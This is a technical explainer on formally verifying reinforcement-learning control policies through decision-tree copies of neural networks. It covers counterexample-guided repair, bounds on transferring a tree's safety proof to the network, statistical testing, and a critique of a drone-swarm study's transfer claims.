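|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, mean steps verified | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
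| Cart-pole, mean score out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain-car, runs ending in a proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain-car, mean score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On cart-pole, the loop without counterexamples achieved about three quarters of VESPA's gain, so much of the improvement came from retraining repeatedly and keeping the trees that verified best. Counterexamples mainly sped up progress. VESPA verified an average of 85 steps after two rounds, while the other loop needed ten. The final gap is hard to interpret because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of VESPA's 48 runs and in 26 of the other loop's, which leaves only lower bounds to compare. No tree passed for all 200 steps.

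The cart-pole trees also got worse at their task. König and colleagues suggest this happened because retraining stopped each run at step 200, while the score covers 500 steps. A tree can then learn behavior, such as a slow drift along the track, that causes no failure in the first 200 steps but does by step 500. Retraining over the full 500 steps would test this explanation.

Mountain-car is easier to verify because it has two state variables instead of four and the verifier can drop every set that has reached the goal. VESPA's proofs cover all the standard start positions, whereas earlier proofs covered 15–30% of them, according to the paper. The advantage over the loop without counterexamples was 27 proofs to 21 when the trees kept their redundant branches, but only 26 to 25 when the researchers had pruned those branches first. The researchers found no systematic effect of pruning, so the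 difference between these two margins may be due to chance.

### Failures that ordinary tests miss

König and colleagues also tested 21 cart-pole trees extracted with VIPER, with limits of 2 to 128 leaves. None passed verification for 200 steps. The team then simulated runs from 100 million random start states, and 20 of the 21 trees failed before step 200. Verification was therefore correct to fail for those 20 trees, although the verifier may have given the wrong step for the failure. The remaining tree, which has depth 9 and a near-maximal score, has neither a proof nor a known failure.

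Another high-scoring tree, with depth 10, failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts. A test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,300 of including such a start, and it would take about 25 million runs to have a 95% chance of finding one. The failures would also barely change the average score, lowering it by only 0.00006 points even if every failed run lost all 500 points.

The ten-step proof covers every start, including the 12 bad ones, but it missed these failures because it covers only the first fifth of a second, when the pole is still within its limits. Testing covers the whole run but only a few starts, so both methods miss failures that occur late in a run and only from rare starts.

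Whether such a tree is acceptable depends on the guarantee required. No verifier can prove the strict guarantee that the tree succeeds from every start, because it fails from some of them. But if the starts are random and the guarantee allows a 1% chance of failure, a failure rate of 12 in 100 million is far below the limit.

### Replaying the counterexample on the network

A counterexample that is real for the tree may be spurious for the network. If the network will stay in control, someone has to replay the counterexample on it, from the same state and with the same random events, to see whether the network also fails.

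If the network fails, the replay proves that the network is unsafe in the simulator, however poorly the tree copies it. If the network survives, it and the tree must have chosen different actions at some step, because identical actions would have led to the same failure. The network visits the state where they first differ, so that state is direct evidence of a disagreement that matters for transfer. It is also a good example to add to the training data, labelled with the network's action. Surviving one replay does not rule out similar faults in the network, so it is better to replay many starts from the same region.

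In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues use this kind of replay to search for faults. Their networks read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it. Their surrogate is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, instead of a tree. They start checking the automaton while it is still a crude copy of the network. Whenever the check finds a forbidden sequence that the automaton accepts, they run the network on that sequence. If the network accepts it too, they have found a fault. Otherwise, they use the sequence to correct the automaton.

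This search found faults in 109 of 138 test problems and took 21 seconds on average. Building an accurate automaton before checking it found faults in only 30 and took 444 seconds. A crude surrogate can therefore be good enough for finding faults, as long as each fault is replayed. Purely random testing found faults in 122 problems but took 92 seconds, and its failing sequences were ten times as long and harder to learn from. In 81 of the 109 problems, the automaton also revealed a loop that produced many more failing sequences when repeated.

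*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a similar loop for physical systems whose simulations can take hours. Engineers search a fast surrogate of the system for failing runs, check each one on the original, and refine the surrogate if the original does not fail. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the equivalent for a network simplified by merging neurons.

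Replay can't find faults that only the network has, such as the Turtlebot network's collision with a wall, because a safe surrogate gives no counterexample to replay.

### A repaired tree may be a worse copy

A repair makes the tree safer, but not necessarily more like the network. VESPA retrains for reward, without comparing the tree's actions to a network's. If it started from a tree that imitated a network, each round could move the tree further from that network.

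Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, try to change the policy as little as possible. Their policies are ensembles of trees that imitate networks, and each leaf holds a score for every action. They simulate runs until some fail, then search each failing run for the decision that first made failure possible. In the state where the policy took this action, some policy could still have guaranteed safety, but the action could lead to a state from which no policy can. An optimiser then finds the smallest total change to the leaf scores that prevents the bad action from being chosen in those states. If changing the scores isn't enough, the method adds another tree.

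Repairing the policy often worked well. In one version of the Airbus parts-storage task, the original policy was unsafe from every start. The repaired policy passed verification and reached the goal in 100% of runs, up from 69%. In most other tasks the verifier ran out of time or memory, although the share of unsafe starts usually fell sharply. Simulation found nearly all the faults, and leaving out the verifier changed the share of unsafe starts in only one task. But Cascioli and colleagues measured safety on at most 10,000 starts in each task, too few to reveal a failure as rare as the one in the depth-10 cart-pole tree.

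A leaf covers a whole box of states, so changing its scores can also change actions in states that had no fault. In one block-stacking task, repairing 15 bad decisions this way cut the share of unsafe starts from 1.3% to zero, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 91.8% to 37.3% because the repaired policy began repeating the same moves in a cycle. Cascioli and colleagues also tried adding, for each fault, a separate tree that penalises one action in one exact state. With this repair, 92.7% of runs reached the goal, but 0.9% of starts were still unsafe.

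The choice between these repairs depends on safety and performance if the tree will control the system, but if the tree stands in for a network, it should depend on what the network would do in the faulty state. If the network would choose a different action from the tree, adding that state to the training data with the network's label can make the tree both safer and more accurate. If the network would choose the same bad action, the tree has copied it correctly, and changing the tree would hide a possible fault in the network. After any repair, the old disagreement rate no longer applies and must be remeasured on fresh runs of the network.

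## What the proof says about the network, and for how many steps

When the network stays in control, how much a proof about the tree implies about the network depends on how often the two policies disagree and how long a run lasts.

### The basic bound

If the tree and the network start in the same state, with the same random events, their runs are identical up to the first disagreement, as before. If they never disagree within H steps, either both runs fail or neither does. Only a run with a disagreement can fail for the network and not for the tree, so

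P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + ρ,

where ρ is again the chance that a run contains at least one disagreement. Exchanging the two policies in the argument shows that the network's failure probability is also at least P(tree fails) − ρ.

Most papers report the disagreement rate ε instead of ρ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Over the H steps of a run, the chances of disagreement add up to Hε, so ρ ≤ Hε and

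P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + Hε.

Farooq and Iqbal state this bound in their drone study. If a tree fails in 0.3% of 200-step runs and ε is 0.00002, the network fails in at most 0.3% + 0.4% = 0.7% of runs. This is a worst-case bound because it counts any run that contains a disagreement as a possible failure.

The disagreement rate ε can be measured on the states that either policy visits. Since ρ is the same whichever policy is in control, Hε is an upper limit on ρ in both cases. But the two values of ε can differ greatly. Suppose 1% of 200-step runs contain a disagreement. When the network is in control, each of those runs contains only one disagreement, so ε is 0.01 × 1/200 = 0.00005 and Hε is 1%. When the tree is in control, its first wrong action leads to unfamiliar states where it disagrees with the network 100 more times. Now ε is 0.01 × 101/200 = 0.00505 and Hε is 101%, which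 is correct but useless as a limit because ρ can't exceed 100%.

This bound grows in proportion to the horizon, while the T²ε bound on behaviour cloning grows with its square, because the two measure different things. In the Rρ bound from Foster and colleagues, R is H points for a cart-pole score, which gives H × Hε. A run can fail only once, so for the failure probability R is 1 and the bound is Hε. The two bounds are equally strict as a proportion of the maximum loss. With 200 steps and ε = 0.001, the quadratic bound allows a loss of 40 points out of 200, and the linear bound allows failure in 20% of runs.

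Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves a slightly tighter bound, 1 − (1 − ε)^H. The bound requires the two policies' action probabilities to differ by at most ε after every history that either policy might produce. Two deterministic policies either match completely or not at all in any one state, so they can meet this condition with ε below 1 only if they agree in every state they reach. For a deterministic tree and network, the formula still holds if they have the same chance ε of disagreeing at each step, given that they have agreed so far.

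### The faithful horizon

Let δ be the largest failure probability that the system's users will accept, p_n the tree's failure probability within n steps, and ρ_n the chance of a disagreement within n steps. The slack is δ − p_n. The faithful horizon is the largest n for which

ρ_n ≤ δ − p_n.

The network also provably meets the limit up to that step. "Faithful horizon" is not an established term, and the calculations in this subsection are original applications of the basic bound.

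Suppose the tree never fails, the limit is 1%, and the chance of disagreement is a constant 0.1% per step. The chance that the tree and the network have disagreed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.996% after 10 steps and 1.09% after 11, so the faithful horizon is 10 steps, or a fifth of a second in cart-pole. The median first disagreement comes near step 693, because 0.999⁶⁹³ is almost exactly one half. The horizon is so much shorter because a slack of 1% allows only one run in a hundred to contain a disagreement, so the earliest disagreements determine it.

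For a 200-step run with the same slack, ε must be at most 0.01/200 = 0.00005, which is one disagreement in 20,000 decisions, or 99.995% fidelity. One of the closest copies described so far, the linear cart-pole rule that Vasic and colleagues extracted, matched its network a little more than 99% of the time. If it disagreed at a steady rate of 0.9% per step, a slack of 1% would cover only one step.

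The slack usually shrinks as the run goes on, because the tree has more time to fail. In the earlier model of a pole that is upright, leaning or fallen, the failure probability is about 0.1% in two steps and 0.4% in five. If the limit is 1% and the chance of disagreement is 0.1% per step, the two risks add up to 0.90% after five steps and 1.09% after six, so the faithful horizon is 5 steps, half the horizon for a tree that never fails.

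Real disagreements tend to cluster, which can make Hε much larger than ρ. *Learning When to Stop* describes a similar loss in a related problem, where a learner halts when it can't be confident of the expert's action. If the learner guarantees each step separately and adds up the risks, the number of recorded runs it needs grows with H². Treating the whole stretch up to the first disagreement as one unit removes this factor if the total cost of a run doesn't grow with its length.

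The same idea applies to measuring a faithful horizon. Run the network many times, ask the tree for its action at every step, and note when the first disagreement occurs in each run. For any n, each run then gives a yes-or-no answer to the question of whether the two disagreed within n steps. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval for data of this kind. If k of N runs contain a disagreement, its upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that solves

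Σ_{j≤k} C(N, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^{N−j} = 0.05,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N. At that p, a result as low as k would occur only 5% of the time. With 10,000 runs and a slack of 1%, k can be at most 83. The faithful horizon is then the last step by which no more than 83 runs have had a disagreement.

Choosing this step after looking at the data doesn't weaken the confidence level. Let m be the first step at which the true chance of disagreement exceeds the slack, so choosing m or any later step is an error. The disagreement count never falls over time, so this error can occur only if the count at m is also low enough to pass. Under the Clopper–Pearson limit, this happens at most 5% of the time.

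### Why a guarantee for every start is lost

Even if the tree provably keeps the pole up from every start state and the network has matched it in every test run, the strict guarantee doesn't carry over to the network. For example, the network might push the wrong way and then drop the pole only when the starting angle is between 0.03 and 0.0300001 radians. Starting angles span 0.1 radians, so about one run in a million begins in this interval. A test of 299 runs would miss it 99.97% of the time, and a million runs would miss it 37% of the time. More runs would probably find this interval, but no finite number rules out a narrower one.

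A tree proven safe from every start has a failure probability of zero however the starts are distributed, so all of δ is available as slack. The proof supports a weaker claim about the network, that it fails with probability at most ρ when its starts have the same distribution as in the test.

Keeping the strict claim requires a proof that the tree and the network agree in every state the tree can reach, because their runs would then be identical. The proof requires verifying the network itself, but only one decision at a time and only on the states the tree reaches.

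### Weighting disagreements by their harm

Both ρ and Hε treat a wrong push near the upright position as if it could cause failure. A better bound would weight each disagreement by how much it raises the risk of failure. Lemma 2.1 of the VIPER paper does this for rewards, using the network's value function to evaluate each of the tree's actions. Swapping the two policies in that lemma and replacing reward with failure gives a bound suited to transferring the guarantee from the tree to the network. This bound is an original derivation, not a published theorem.

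Let p_h(s) be the tree's probability of failing within h steps from state s, as defined earlier for model checking. Suppose the network is in state s at step t and chooses action a. The weight of that choice is

w_t(s) = Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) · p_{H−t}(s′) − p_{H−t+1}(s).

The first term is the chance of failure if the network makes this decision and the tree makes all later ones. The second is the chance if the tree makes this decision too. The weight is zero if the two agree or if the run has already failed. The network's failure probability is then

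P(network fails) = P(tree fails) + Σ_t E[w_t(s_t)],

where s_t is the state that the network visits at step t and E is the average over runs.

The proof replaces one decision at a time, as in DAgger's bound, but starts from a run in which the tree makes every decision. Switching decision t from the tree to the network changes the failure probability by the average weight at that step, and these changes add up to the sum above. The average must be taken over the states the network visits, whereas ρ can be measured on the states either policy visits.

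Bastani and colleagues used the network's value function because they wanted to know how well the tree would perform. For transferring a guarantee to the network, it is better to use the tree's value function, which a model checker can calculate. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes failure probabilities within k steps by the same kind of backward recursion. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) has already replaced reward with failure in Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma, a general result of the same form as Lemma 2.1, to limit the risk while a driving policy trains under an expert's supervision.

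Suppose the tree and the network disagree in 2% of the states that the network visits, or four times in an average 200-step run. Hε is then 4, which says nothing about a probability. Now suppose that 99% of the disagreements happen near the upright position, where the network's choice raises the failure probability by 0.0001, and 1% happen in critical states, where it raises it by 0.2. The weighted total is

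3.96 × 0.0001 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.0084,

so the network's failure probability is only 0.84 percentage points above the tree's. The few disagreements in critical states account for about 95% of that increase. Farooq and Iqbal's drones suggest that such a pattern can occur, since only 7% of the disagreements there happened within two grid cells of another drone.

Some weights may be negative, because the network may choose a safer action than the tree. These negative weights lower the result of the equation. A cautious user can set them to zero and still have a valid upper bound.

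The equation is exact only if the network's runs take place in the same model that the checker used to calculate p_h. Upper bounds on p_h alone aren't enough, because the weight subtracts one probability from another, and the subtracted probability needs a lower bound.

The other difficulty is the number of runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, allows an error of (b − a)·√(ln(1/α)/2N) for N runs, where a and b are the smallest and largest possible totals for one run and 1 − α is the confidence level. In the example, the total of 0.84% is only 0.16 percentage points below 1%. Even if no run's total weight could exceed 1, confirming at 95% confidence that the total is below 1% would take about 585,000 runs. Methods that exploit the rarity of large weights should need fewer. The weights can also show where a better copy would tighten the bound most, which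 takes less computation.

*SPoRt* (2025) bounds the risk by multiplying at each step instead of adding. If no transition is more than α times as likely under a new policy as under a base policy, the bound on the failure probability grows by a factor of α per step. With α = 1.01, a failure probability of 0.1% under the base policy becomes at most about 0.73% under the new policy over 200 steps. An ordinary tree can't serve as the base policy in general, because it gives every action but one a probability of zero, so a single disagreement with the network can make the ratio infinite. A tree whose leaves hold probabilities could work if it gives enough probability to every action the network might take.

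### Continuous actions

With continuous actions, the tree's and network's actions match exactly too rarely for the bounds above to help. The distance between the two runs is a more useful measure. The recursion below is an original derivation from standard steps.

Start both policies in the same state and let d(t) be the distance between the tree's state and the network's state at step t. Two things can make the next states differ:

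- The tree and the network choose different actions. Let b be the largest difference this can make to the next state, starting from any state that the tree visits.
- The network's run is already in a different state from the tree's. Let L be the largest factor by which one step under the network's control can multiply the distance between two states. This is the Lipschitz constant of the network's closed loop.

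The distance between the next states is at most the sum of these two effects, so

d(t+1) ≤ L·d(t) + b.

Because d(0) = 0, repeating this n times gives

d(n) ≤ b · (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

for any L other than 1, and d(n) ≤ nb if L is 1.

With b = 0.001 and L = 1.1, the gap can reach 1.16 after 50 steps. With L = 0.9, it stays below 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01 however long the run lasts. The copy is equally good in both cases, but the network's control damps small deviations when L = 0.9 and can amplify them when L = 1.1.

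A gap this small is harmless if the tree's proof leaves enough margin. Suppose the proof keeps the pole within 0.06 radians of vertical and failure occurs at 12 degrees, or about 0.209 radians, which leaves a margin of 0.149 radians. With b = 0.001, the network stays within the failure angle for 29 steps if L = 1.1, and indefinitely if L = 0.9. If L and b are proven bounds, the tree's strict guarantee carries over to the network for those steps from every starting state, which no amount of sampling can establish.

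*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) uses a margin in the same way for reaching a goal. If one controller settles within a distance d* of the goal and another stays within δ of the first (here δ is a distance, not a failure probability), the second settles within d* + δ of the goal. The result is probabilistic. A larger δ makes the two runs less likely to drift more than δ apart, but it also weakens the claim about the goal.

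*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies a policy learned on a simplified model and then used on the full system. It bounds the mismatch between the two in one step and derives a probability of staying safe up to a given time. It suggests imposing a stricter safety limit in the simplified model to allow for the mismatch. The equivalent for a tree is to prove that it meets a stricter limit than the system needs.

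The recursion doesn't require the tree to be smooth, so it applies even though a tree's output jumps at every threshold. By contrast, *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a performance bound for copied policies that assumes Lipschitz dynamics, rewards and policies. That bound doesn't cover an ordinary tree, which isn't Lipschitz because of these jumps.

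Finding L and b is the hard part, because both are worst cases over a region of states. Sampling can underestimate them, and calculating them properly requires analysing the network, which the tree was meant to avoid. L can also exceed 1 in a stable system, because a deviation may grow for a few steps before it shrinks. Weighting the state variables differently when measuring distance sometimes brings L below 1.

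### Testing the network directly

The main objection to proving a property of the tree and transferring it to the network is that the transfer requires measuring how often the two disagree. That measurement requires runs of the network, and anyone who has those runs can count how many fail.

Quality Digest gives the usual formula for a test without failures,

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R),

where C is the confidence level and R is the success rate to be shown. For 95% confidence in a 95% success rate, n is 59. For a 99% success rate it is 299, because a system that fails 1% of the time would get through 299 runs without failing only 0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95% of the time. So 299 clean runs already show, at 95% confidence, that the network fails in under 1% of runs, with no tree and no proof.

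Showing that ρ is below 1% also takes 299 runs, but the tree has to match the network at every step, which means 59,800 decisions if each run has 200 steps. A direct test only requires that the network not fail in any run.

If the tree is provably safe, direct testing never gives a higher upper limit on the network's failure probability than transfer does from the same runs. Every failed run of the network must contain a disagreement with the tree, since otherwise the tree would have failed too, so there are never more failures than runs with a disagreement. For example, if the network never fails in 299 runs but disagrees with the tree in 100 of them, the upper limit is 1% from direct testing and about 38% from transfer.

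The tree also doesn't help when the limit on failure probability is very small. Showing that this probability is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, and showing that the tree and the network disagree that rarely takes about as many runs without a disagreement.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents an acceptance test for policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. The test counts a run as a failure if the policy exceeds a safety budget or misses its goal, so a policy can't look safe by ending its runs early. The buyer accepts the policy only if the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate is below a chosen threshold. The buyer then repeats the test with different amounts of sensor and action noise to find the conditions under which the policy is reliable.

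These sample sizes are valid only if the runs are independent, so GS and colleagues reset the simulator for every run and draw a new start state and new noise. The steps within a run aren't independent, as Foster and colleagues point out, so 299 runs of 200 steps don't count as 59,800 separate trials. Estimating ε from one random step per run would make the samples independent, but it would take about 60,000 runs to show that ε is below 0.00005, far more than counting whole runs requires.

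Some common shortcuts also give false confidence. Budde and colleagues warn against intervals based on the normal approximation, which for some probabilities contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level. After a test without failures, the textbook version has zero width, as if the network could never fail. They also warn against checking the interval after each run and stopping once it is narrow enough. Repeating a failed test until a batch of 299 runs has no failures is also misleading, because even a bad network will eventually pass.

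### What the tree still adds

A low disagreement rate covers many properties at once, because Yu's bound applies to the whole distribution of runs and therefore to any success measure or safety statistic that depends on the run. If 299 runs show that ρ is below 1%, every probability calculated for the tree over that horizon is within one percentage point of the network's, even for properties nobody had thought of when the runs were done. Direct testing can't safely do this, because a property someone noticed in the runs must be tested on fresh runs.

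The tree can also give a tighter upper limit on the network's failure probability when failures are fairly common. Suppose a model checker shows that the tree fails in exactly 5% of runs, and the tree matches the network throughout 299 runs, 15 of which fail. Direct testing gives a limit of about 7.6%, while adding the 1% limit on disagreement to the tree's 5% gives 6%. The second limit is lower because the tree's failure rate is known exactly, which leaves only the uncertainty about disagreement. This comparison is an original calculation, and it depends on a correct model and on disagreements being much rarer than failures.

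For very rare faults, like the one in the depth-10 cart-pole tree, the tree is more useful as a guide to where the network might fail. A verifier checks regions instead of samples, so replaying its counterexamples on the network can expose a fault that a few hundred random runs would almost certainly miss. But if the network doesn't fail in the replay, that doesn't lower the upper bound on its overall failure probability.

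## Checking a published claim of transfer

Farooq and Iqbal's drone study of June 2026 is a useful test case because it copies networks into decision trees, proves properties of the trees, and then applies the results to the networks. Farooq and Iqbal conclude that simulation confirms that the verified safety properties transfer, and they report enough numbers for an outsider to check that conclusion. The calculations here are original and based on those numbers, except where attributed to Farooq and Iqbal or other sources.

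### The drone study

A team of three, five or seven drones searches a 20-by-20 grid for three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays still or moves up, down, left or right. It can detect targets within two cells and send one of 128 messages to drones up to eight cells away. A run ends once the team has captured all three targets, or after 200 steps. The main results are for five drones.

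Farooq and Iqbal trained the networks by reinforcement learning and copied them into trees with CART. Trees that received only a drone's 14 raw observations matched the network in 78.2% of test decisions. With 50 features, including hand-designed ones about positions, messages and the task, fidelity rose to 97.9%. Each of these trees has a depth of 15 and about 1,800 internal nodes, or questions. Fidelity also depended on the type of message. It was only 84.7% and 86.3% for two other kinds of network, whose drones exchange continuous signals.

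To verify the trees, Farooq and Iqbal translated them into models for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. One model of all five drones would be too large, so each model follows two drones and uses estimates for how the others behave. Every collision involves a pair, so if the models are right, the sum of the ten pairs' collision probabilities is an upper limit on the chance of any collision. A property of the whole team, such as every drone staying connected to the others, needs a different argument.

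The trees met 16 of the 18 properties, including all five safety properties. The main result is a collision probability of 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The trees captured all three targets in only 43.8% of runs, missing the required 50%, and also failed a requirement that the drones take on different roles. One of the 16 properties they met, that every run eventually ends, seems to hold for any policy, because the simulator stops each run at step 200.

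An assessor should also ask where the 1% limit comes from. The study cites a 1983 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, but the circular's 2022 edition, *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance*, gives pilots practical advice and sets no limit on collision probability. If the chance of a collision were 1% per mission, a team that flew 100 missions would have a 63% chance of at least one.

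### Which policy will run

The study's conclusion is about the networks, so an assessor should assume that the networks will control the drones. But the 0.3% is a result about the PRISM model. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge in their discussion that they verify an abstraction, not the networks, and they don't claim that their bounds are provably cautious. The abstract is less careful and describes simulation as "confirming" that the properties transfer.

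*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) has a similar gap, because it verifies systems in which a learned model replaces the camera. It states that its guarantees hold for the surrogate system and that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the real camera. The same wording would suit the drone study.

### On whose states the researchers measured fidelity

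A claim about the networks should be tested on states from runs that the networks control. Farooq and Iqbal's 20,000 test examples come from the same collection as the training data. If they split that collection example by example, a test state may be one step away from a training state in the same run, which makes it easier to predict than a state from a new run. Holding out whole runs avoids this problem.

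The average agreement of 97.9% also has a reported spread of 1.2 points, so a tree 1.2 points below the average disagrees with its network in 3.3% of decisions instead of 2.1%.

Fidelity measures how often a tree and its network agree on single decisions, but transfer depends on ρ, the chance that they disagree at least once in a run. Farooq and Iqbal later simulated 10,000 runs of the networks. They could have measured ρ directly, with little extra computation, by also computing the trees' actions at every step of those runs.

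### What the model approximates

Farooq and Iqbal list three sources of error:

- The trees disagree with the networks in about 2% of decisions.
- Some leaves contain training examples with different actions, and the PRISM model has to represent this mixture somehow. Varying this part of the model changed the results by less than 0.1 points.
- The behaviour of neighbouring drones comes from averages over simulated runs, and an error here could make the 0.3% too high or too low.

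The second and third errors make the PRISM model differ from the trees. Running the trees in the simulator would be a useful check. If they collided in 0.3% of runs there too, the PRISM model would probably be accurate, and any remaining gap would come from the difference between trees and networks. The study's transfer test compares PRISM results for the trees with simulated results for the networks, so errors from the two sources could cancel unnoticed.

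### Whether the bound fits the slack

The slack is 0.7 points, but Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case bound adds Hε, which is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, or 420%. They call the bound vacuous themselves.

Hε fits within the slack only if ε is at most 0.007/200 = 0.000035, a fidelity of 99.9965%. The trees disagree with the network 600 times as often as that. Larger trees are unlikely to close this gap, since increasing the depth from 15 to 20 only raised fidelity from 97.9% to 98.3%. At a steady disagreement rate of 2.1%, the faithful horizon is zero steps, because the first decision alone uses three times the slack.

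If the disagreements were independent, about half of all runs would contain one by step 33 (0.979³³ ≈ 0.496), and only 1.4% would finish all 200 steps without one (0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.014).

These figures assume one decision per step, but each tree chooses an action for a single drone, so a team of five makes five decisions per step. If the 2.1% applies to each drone's decision, the worst-case sum for the team is 21 instead of 4.2. If disagreements were independent, half of the runs would contain one by step 7. The true ρ could be much smaller if disagreements cluster, but the study doesn't report it.

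### What simulation adds

The evidence for transfer therefore comes from the 10,000 simulated runs of the networks. Farooq and Iqbal compare six of the 18 properties:

| Property | Requirement | Tree, from PRISM | Network, simulated | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
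| Minimum separation kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All three targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

The networks did slightly better than the PRISM model predicted on all six properties, and the verdict was the same each time. This is good evidence that the networks rarely collide under the tested conditions, but most of that evidence doesn't depend on the trees. A collision rate of 0.2% means about 20 collisions in 10,000 runs, so direct testing alone gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3%, well below 1%.

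The table also omits two of the five safety properties, deadlock and connectivity. The tree and the network may fail in different runs even if their rates are similar, so a start that is safe for the tree may not be safe for the network. The networks' reported task success rate is 73.8%, which conflicts with the 48.2% in the table if success means capturing all three targets, as the reward scheme suggests.

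The study used five random seeds, and the printed intervals are consistent with 10,000 runs in total. If each seed produced a separately trained network, the 0.2% collision rate is an average over five networks. All 20 collisions could then come from one network's 2,000 runs, which would put that network at the 1% limit. Reporting the results for each network would show whether this happened.

### Why the safety results are close

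Farooq and Iqbal attribute the small safety gaps to the fact that only 7% of disagreements occur within two cells of another drone. Another 68% occur where a drone has at least three neighbours in communication range. They argue that this explains why the gaps are larger for capturing targets, which depends more on coordination.

The explanation is plausible but doesn't give a useful bound. Seven per cent of 4.2 disagreements is 0.29 per drone in a full run, or 42 times the slack. A disagreement far from other drones can also send a drone along a different path that leads to a collision later.

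The 7% is also hard to interpret without knowing how much time drones spend that close together. If they spend 3.5% of their time within two cells of each other, the tree disagrees with the network in 4.2% of those states, twice its average rate. At 14%, the disagreement rate there would be half the average. The weighted equation for transfer could turn the explanation into a bound. Farooq and Iqbal's pair models could provide estimates of the collision probabilities it requires, although errors in the models would carry over to the bound.

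### Two statements that do not hold

Farooq and Iqbal write that the safety gaps all lie within their 95% intervals, but the separation gap of 0.6 points is twice its interval of ±0.29, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. By the printed numbers, the other gaps exceed their intervals too, though rounding could account for the collision gap. The PRISM model and the networks probably do differ, but the difference happens to be in the safe direction and is too small to change any verdict.

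The study also allows for an added error of up to 1.68 percentage points in the collision probability and concludes that the total stays below 1%. Added to the tree's 0.3%, that error could bring the total to 1.98%. The true error may be much smaller, but this allowance can't prove that the total stays below 1%.

### What the evidence supports

The evidence about the networks is statistical and applies to the starts and conditions that Farooq and Iqbal tested. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent actual use. In the drone study, the drones start at random positions and communicate over eight cells. Farooq and Iqbal warn that their results don't cover drones that start in a cluster, near the boundary or in a deliberately difficult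 arrangement.

They add that users can change the distribution of starts in the PRISM model and verify safety again without fitting new trees. This updates only the result for the trees. The fidelity measurement and the 10,000 simulated runs used the old starts, so users have to repeat both for the new ones.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, show how to check whether a model still applies in a new environment. They build a model that gives a range for each probability and verify it. Then they collect data in the new environment and estimate the chance that its true probabilities lie within those ranges. They report how safe the system is if the model applies, and how likely the model is to apply.

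### The proposed remedy

Farooq and Iqbal also propose using an interval Markov chain, a model with ranges of probabilities, to make their own results more cautious. *Uncertain Models*, in the manual for the model checker PRISM, gives an example in which a variable keeps its value with probability 0.8 to 0.9 and changes with probability 0.1 to 0.2. PRISM then calculates the highest failure probability that any choice of probabilities within the ranges can produce.

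For the drones, the ranges would be 99% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability of each action in each context (a group of similar situations). Farooq and Iqbal expect intervals 0.03 to 0.05 wide. They estimate that the collision bound would rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still below the limit, and that verification would take two to three times as long.

Those widths look too small. A calibration with 1,000 runs gave a median of 87 samples per context. Even if an action never occurs in 87 samples, its interval runs from 0 to

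1 − 0.005^(1/87) = 0.059.

With 87 samples, an action that occurs about half the time has an interval roughly 0.28 wide. Half of the contexts have 87 samples or fewer, so their intervals are at least as wide for the same action frequencies. The resulting collision bound could well exceed 0.8%, which is only 0.2 percentage points below the limit.

Having 99% confidence in each interval also doesn't give 99% confidence in the whole model. With 1,000 intervals, about ten would miss the true value on average. The usual solution is to divide the permitted chance of error among all the transitions. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes and improves this method. For 1,000 intervals and 99% confidence overall, each interval needs 99.999% confidence. If an action never occurs in 87 samples, the interval for its probability then extends up to 0.13. Meggendorfer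 and colleagues report that better statistical methods need up to a hundred times fewer samples in some cases.

Another problem is that an average over a context may not hold in every state within it, and more samples would not fix this. Suppose a drone moves left in 10% of the samples from some context, because it moves left 20% of the time in half of the states and never in the others. An interval from 7% to 13% contains the average but not the rate in any state. A run that keeps returning to the states where the drone sometimes moves left could then have a higher collision risk than the model allows.

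In *DARSY*, Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026) build intervals that must hold for every state in a region. Their tool takes each sampled outcome and works out where the same random event could have led from any other state in the region. This requires a known limit on how much a small change in the state can affect the next state. The tool also divides the permitted chance of error among all its intervals. The experiments use 1,000 to 100,000 samples for each combination of region and action. The tool would need changes to work for the drones, because a network may choose different actions in two neighbouring states.

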